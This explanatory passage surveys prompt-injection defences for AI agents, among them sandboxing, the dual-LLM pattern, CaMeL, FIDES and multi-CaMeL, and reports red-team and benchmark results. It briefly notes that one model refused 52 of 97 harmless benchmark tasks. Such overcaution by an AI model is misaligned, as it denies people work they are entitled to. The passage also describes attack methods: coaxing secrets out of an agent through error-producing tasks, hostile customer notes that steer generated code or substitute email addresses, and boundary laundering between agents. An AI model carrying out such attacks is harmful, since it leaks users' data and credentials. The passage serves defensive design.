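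In 2026 NVIDIA's red team described six months of assessments of AI agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously. The agents it managed to exploit typically had the same weaknesses:

- Nothing restricted who could use the agent.
- The agent had tools that could run arbitrary code.
- There was no egress control.
- The agent could read secrets in plain text.

The most common weakness was a lack of access control. The testers found several agents that held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network. They also found keys and tokens in code repositories, saved command histories and environment variables. The team doesn't report how many agents it tested or how many had each weakness, so its findings are useful as a checklist but don't show how common these failures are.

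Where egress control was in place, it made the testers' work slower and less reliable. They had to do everything through the agent, get past filters on its output and start again when it began refusing. Even so, they often obtained credentials through the chat. They gave the agent a series of ordinary-looking tasks that produced errors, then led it to conclude that a secret was causing them, and the agent revealed the secret in its reply. Egress control doesn't block the agent's normal replies, which is why NVIDIA recommends keeping long-lived secrets out of the sandbox.

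### The sales spreadsheet in three environments

Suppose a request in the question box, or a customer's note, has led the model to write hostile Python. The table compares three places where the wholesaler might run that code. In the middle column, the whole application is in a container, along with its key. In the last column, only the model's code is in the sandbox, which receives a copy of the spreadsheet and returns a result. The table applies to a container and a sandbox that have no flaws of their own.

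| What the code tries to do | Bare host | Container with open network access | Sandbox with no network and one file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the model provider's key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails, because the key is elsewhere |
| Read other files | Reads whatever the application's account can read | Reads files in the container and any folders it shares with the host | Finds only the sandbox's own software |
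| Send data to an outside server | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Open a reverse shell | Succeeds, with control of the application's account | Succeeds, with control inside the container | Fails |
| Change the application for other users | Succeeds if the account can edit the program | Succeeds until the company replaces the container | Fails, because the application is elsewhere |
| Alter the sales figures | Can change the original | Can change the original if the container may write to it | Can change only the copy |
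| Return a false answer | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The container protects the rest of the server, but the key and the sales data are inside it with the hostile code. With open network access, the container would not prevent the kind of data theft Triedman and colleagues demonstrated on CrewAI. An ordinary container with no network, no key and one file would produce the same results as the last column. The type of boundary matters when an attacker can exploit the kernel, in which case a microVM or gVisor gives better protection than an ordinary container.

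The sandbox in the last column still has to let the code read the spreadsheet and return an answer, and an attacker can misuse both. An attacker who types the question can retrieve anything in the file, including other customers' notes. The developer can reduce this exposure by copying only the necessary columns into the sandbox. In an agent, the answer also goes back to the model, which may have an email tool outside the sandbox. Hostile code could return text that causes the model to email the figures to the attacker, so the data would leave without the code opening a connection.

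An attacker can cause a false answer without escaping the sandbox or stealing data. Suppose the wholesaler is thinking of closing its Norwegian depot, and a customer in Norway wants it to stay open. The customer's note might lead the model to write code that counts every Norwegian order twice. The employee would see Norway among the top five countries, with a believable total, even though the sandbox had worked as the developer intended. Making the file read-only wouldn't prevent this, because the program can load the correct figures and add them up wrongly.

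A new sandbox for each question would prevent lasting changes to the application, such as the altered answers in Liu and colleagues' attack. But the customer's note stays in the spreadsheet and can affect every later question whose prompt includes it.

NVIDIA's guidance does not cover manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. The employee could check the totals against the company's accounts if she had a reason to doubt them. The developer could also leave the notes out of the prompt, unless an employee asks what customers have been complaining about.

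## Can an agent be built so that attacker text cannot choose the code?

A customer's note can't change a program that the model finished writing before it saw the note. Several agent designs rely on this. They try to stop an attacker from influencing the code, whereas a sandbox limits what hostile code can reach. The simplest design uses no model-written code.

### A fixed set of functions

The wholesaler could follow NVIDIA's advice and let the model choose only from permitted functions. Suppose the developer writes a single one, `total`, which adds up one column between two dates. The model no longer returns Python, only a request to use the function:

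```json
{"function": "total", "column": "revenue", "from": "2025-03-01", "to": "2025-03-31"}
```

The application checks every part of the request before acting on it. The function must be on the application's list, the column must hold numbers, and the dates must be real and in the right order. If the request passes, the application runs code that the developer wrote and treats the column and dates only as values, much as a parameterised query does.

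Suppose the spreadsheet covers 2025. Revenue is its only column of numbers, so there are 365 × 366 ÷ 2 = 66,795 valid requests, one for each range of dates. A customer whose note completely controlled the model could only choose among these. The employee might get February's revenue when she asked for March's, but she could easily notice if the application showed the dates beside the total.

The arguments a model passes to functions need as much care as the list of functions it can call. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe applications in which the model can only use existing tools but fills in a web address or record number itself. An attacker may then be able to make the server contact a machine inside the company's network or fetch another customer's record. A function that accepts any text as a shell command is worse, because it lets the model run arbitrary commands, just as an execution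 tool would.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach the action-selector pattern. In its version, the result of an action never goes back to the model, so hostile text in that result cannot influence the model.

With only `total`, however, the application can't answer the employee's original question about the top five countries. The developer could add the grouping and sorting operations described earlier, but she would have to write and check a new function for every kind of question she hadn't foreseen.

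### Writing the program before reading the data

The developer can let the model write Python again if the model writes it before any customer's text enters its context. The template would contain the question and the column names but no rows. The application would run the program on the spreadsheet and put the result directly on the page.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest this for an agent that answers questions from databases, very similar to the wholesaler's. The agent can no longer look at a result and judge whether it answers the question. If some orders list the country as "Norway" and others as "NO", a model that has seen the rows might combine them, but one that hasn't will probably count them separately.

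An agent with several tools can work in a similar way by committing to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss at a known address. Hostile text in a calendar entry can change the body of the email, but it can't add a recipient or another tool call.

Such a plan gives less protection if the tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that commits to using only two shell commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

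These designs also depend on the user being honest. If an attacker types the question, the model writes the program the attacker asks for before it reads any data. Planning first would therefore not have stopped Liu and colleagues, who broke into applications by typing into them. Against a hostile user, the wholesaler still needs either fixed functions or both a sandbox and permissions no broader than that user's own.

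### A model that plans and a model that reads

An agent can't find out what customers are complaining about unless a model reads their notes. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request and can request tool calls, but is never given untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text, such as the notes, and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

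Suppose the employee asks for a summary of September's complaints. The privileged model requests the notes, and the controller fetches them, stores them as `$VAR1` and returns only that name to the model. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the notes themselves to the quarantined model and stores its output as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then has the controller display `$VAR2`. The employee reads the summary, but the privileged model never receives the notes or the summary.

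The summary must stay hidden because a hostile note could make the quarantined model repeat the attacker's instructions in it. Willison makes an exception for answers that ordinary code can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

The table shows which of the employee's requests each design could handle.

| Request | `total` alone | Program written before any data is read | The same, with a quarantined model |
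|---|---|---|---|
| What was our revenue in March? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which five countries brought in the most revenue? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What might our revenue be next year? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What are customers complaining about? | No | Only by counting words | Yes |
| Make whatever changes customers ask for in their notes | No | No | Only kinds of change that the program already provides for |

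Willison called his solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. Attackers could also trick users into pasting malicious text into their own requests.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness in the design. In their example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right actions, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. An attacker who can write to the notes can make that model return the attacker's address instead, and the agent then sends the document there.

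### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind designed CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to fix this. Suppose the wholesaler's employee asks the agent to find the contact address in the latest customer note and send the delivery schedule there.

The privileged model writes a whole program from her request and the descriptions of the available tools:

```python
note = get_latest_note()
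address = ask_quarantined("Find the contact address", note, EmailAddress)
schedule = get_delivery_schedule()
send_email(to=address, body=schedule)
```

CaMeL runs this program in its own interpreter for a restricted version of Python (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*) instead of passing it to Python's `exec`. The interpreter parses the program into a tree, evaluates it piece by piece, and makes any tool calls itself.

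The interpreter also labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes labels that record where a value came from and who may read it. The value `address` came from `note`, so its label records that it came from a customer. In effect, CaMeL applies the low-water-mark rule to each value separately, so one hostile note doesn't lower the trust level of everything else in the program.

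Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels. The policy allows or denies the call and gives a reason. The wholesaler's policy might let the agent send delivery schedules only to addresses in the wholesaler's customer records. If a hostile note supplied a different address, the interpreter would stop before sending anything, and the application could ask the employee what to do.

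CaMeL is therefore an agent that runs model-written code, but the model writes the code without having read anything from outside.

In a passage that Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks with attacks planted in the data. The claim is about security, not task completion. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed 59.79% of the tasks (58 of 97). Its results by task group are consistent with 12 of 16 completed in banking and 5 of 20 in travel.

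The share of AgentDojo tasks an agent completes depends heavily on the model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models without any defence, and they completed between 23% and 89% of the tasks.

### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee *control-flow integrity*. An agent has it if every run stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan specifies which tools the agent will call, and in what order, for any results it might receive, so untrusted text can't add a call to the plan.

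However, untrusted text can influence which planned calls run. Suppose the program issues a refund if the quarantined model finds that a customer's note reports damaged goods, and otherwise sends a standard reply. A customer who lies about damage gets the refund. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering* and don't count it as a violation, because the refund was already in the plan.

Untrusted text can also corrupt the values in a planned call. A hostile note can falsify the summary of complaints or replace an address. Only the policies protect against this, and a policy that checks the recipient won't detect a misleading summary.

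Corrupted values are especially dangerous if one of the tools runs code. Suppose the privileged model plans to have the quarantined model write a script for sorting the notes, and then to pass that script to an execution tool. The agent makes exactly the planned calls, but a customer may have influenced the script. To prevent remote code execution, the policies must keep tainted values out of every execution tool.

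### FIDES and answers too small to hold an attack

CaMeL's program has to provide for every possibility in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses its next action after seeing the last result. FIDES hides data in a variable only if showing it to the model would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential. At the wholesaler, the model could see dates and revenue but not the notes.

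FIDES has two basic policies. One allows an action with serious consequences only if neither the decision to take it nor its arguments depend on untrusted data. The other allows information to go only to people who may read all of its sources. For example, if Anna, Ben and Clara may read one file, and Ben, Clara and David may read another, only Ben and Clara may read a text that draws on both.

The model sometimes needs to know something about hidden data before it can continue. FIDES lets it ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. An attacker can use a note to make the answer to "Is this customer asking for a meeting?" wrong, but can't fit an instruction into a yes or no. The developer can then write a policy that lets such an answer influence the next action, even though it came from untrusted text.

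Costa and colleagues tested three designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the figures are dated. The basic agent shows the model everything. The variable-passing agent hides every tool result from the model and gives it no way to inspect them. The task percentages are averages of the published results for AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

| Agent | Successful attacks, policies off | Successful attacks, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
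|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| Variable-passing | 0 | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

The policies stopped every attack on all three agents, including the basic one. FIDES's advantage is that it can do more work while the policies are on, but it still completed only 50% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no protection.

Costa and colleagues call the loss modest and report that, with the stronger model o1, FIDES came within 6.3 points of the basic agent. But they made that comparison with the policies off, when FIDES gives no guarantee.

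The zeros also depend on accurate labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't know in advance where attackers will put their text. They didn't test the restricted answers, which they found unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list six designs, including those described so far. Two others are useful for narrower jobs. In the *map-reduce* pattern, a separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, which a later step combines with the rest. In *context minimisation*, the application deletes the user's request once it is no longer needed, so hostile wording in it can't affect how the model phrases the final reply.

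| Pattern | What hostile text can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Choose the wrong action from the list, if it is in the request | Everything the developer didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | Change the contents of planned calls | Changing course after seeing a result |
| Map-reduce | Get its own document misclassified | Tasks that need several documents read together |
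| Dual model | Corrupt whatever the quarantined model returns | Letting the planner read what it works with |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | Corrupt values and influence planned branches | Actions that the program doesn't provide for |
| Context minimisation | Affect the steps before the deletion | Replies that respond to the user's wording |

All six patterns restrict what the agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as it depends on the current kind of language model. They recommend building agents for specific applications and combining patterns, with precautions such as sandboxes wherever possible.

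### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. In a group of agents, one agent's "user" may be another agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this can break CaMeL's guarantee. Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this later study.

They built a system with an orchestrator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent messages, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a hostile instruction, which did not affect the plans of the database agent or the orchestrator. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request. The messaging agent then planned a second message, an email containing the applicants' details, to an outside address.

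The researchers call this *boundary laundering*. Triedman and colleagues had exploited the same mistake in unprotected systems. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, if the agents can combine tools freely, some honest request will let that data alter another agent's plan.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model can read, and data, which is held in variables that the model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

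They tested both versions on AgentDojo's tasks, dividing the tools among several agents. They ran each model on 949 task-attack pairs under each arrangement. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
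| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

With CaMeL, about nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded against each agent, all through boundary laundering. The low figures in the first column may be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of the harmless tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out most of the attacks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

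GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark on its own, so these results show no measurable benefit from adding CaMeL to it. But the benchmark doesn't test attackers who adapt, as real ones can, because its attacks are fixed. With multi-CaMeL, no wording can add an action to the plan, provided the software has no bugs.

### Lost tasks, extra computation and policies

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four other agents. Running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. The researchers ran CaMeL without policies, so these losses came from having to plan in advance, and strict policies could block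 more tasks.

The loss was smaller for stronger models, which are better at writing a correct program without seeing the data. The researchers also had to add a description of every tool's output format, because the privileged model must write code to handle the output before seeing any.

Better models can't recover every lost task. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that two-model designs cannot handle tasks where the untrusted data itself specifies the sequence of actions.

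Tests on AgentDojo may also make defences look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on both AgentDojo and a new set of tasks. Under attack, GPT-4o without a defence completed about half the tasks in each set, but every defended agent built on GPT-4o completed far fewer of the new tasks.

Extra computation is easier to measure. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an undefended agent, the largest overhead of any defence compared. This would hardly matter for a question that an employee asks a few times a day.

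Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he finds such rules hard to think through. If the policies are too strict, the application will keep asking users for approval, and Anthropic's study of paid testers suggests that they will soon approve nearly everything.

CaMeL's policies also check one call at a time, as the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose policy requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. An agent might spend a long time analysing an alert, only for CaMeL's check to fail at the last step because the plan never included the approval.

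Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines the program before it runs. It turns the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a tool that searches all the possible paths through them. One of its rules is

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)),

where AG means "at every step on every path". The rule prohibits any payment whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source. If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, it returns that path, and the privileged model can revise the program. CaMeLoT doesn't track how many times a loop will run, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

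*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of Python for the plans, because features such as exceptions make it hard to work out in advance how information will flow. But Debenedetti and colleagues chose Python because models write it well.

### Why coding agents are the hardest case

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to set up an unfamiliar project and fix its failing tests. The setup commands are in the README, and the agent's next step depends on the test output. A privileged model that could read neither would have almost nothing to plan with. Deciding what to run largely means reading the repository, whereas the wholesaler's model can write a program to add up revenue without reading the orders.

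In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding agent, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions. Names might be limited to 30 characters, which leaves little room for an instruction. The agent can then use a library but can't see its code, explanations or examples, which programmers often need to fix a bug.

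*Twin Agent* (2026) instead splits the work between two agents. One reads the bug report, which a stranger may have written, and can pass a hint to the other. The second agent changes the code and runs commands but never sees the report, which removes one important channel for attacks. It still reads the repository and the output of its commands, though, so Mozilla's misleading error message could still reach it.

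Even a completely fixed plan could still let an attacker run code. Suppose the programmer's agent could only install the project's packages and then run its tests. Hostile text couldn't change which actions the agent took, but a malicious package could still run its own script during installation, as in NVIDIA's attack on Cursor. The programmer would then have to rely on the sandbox.
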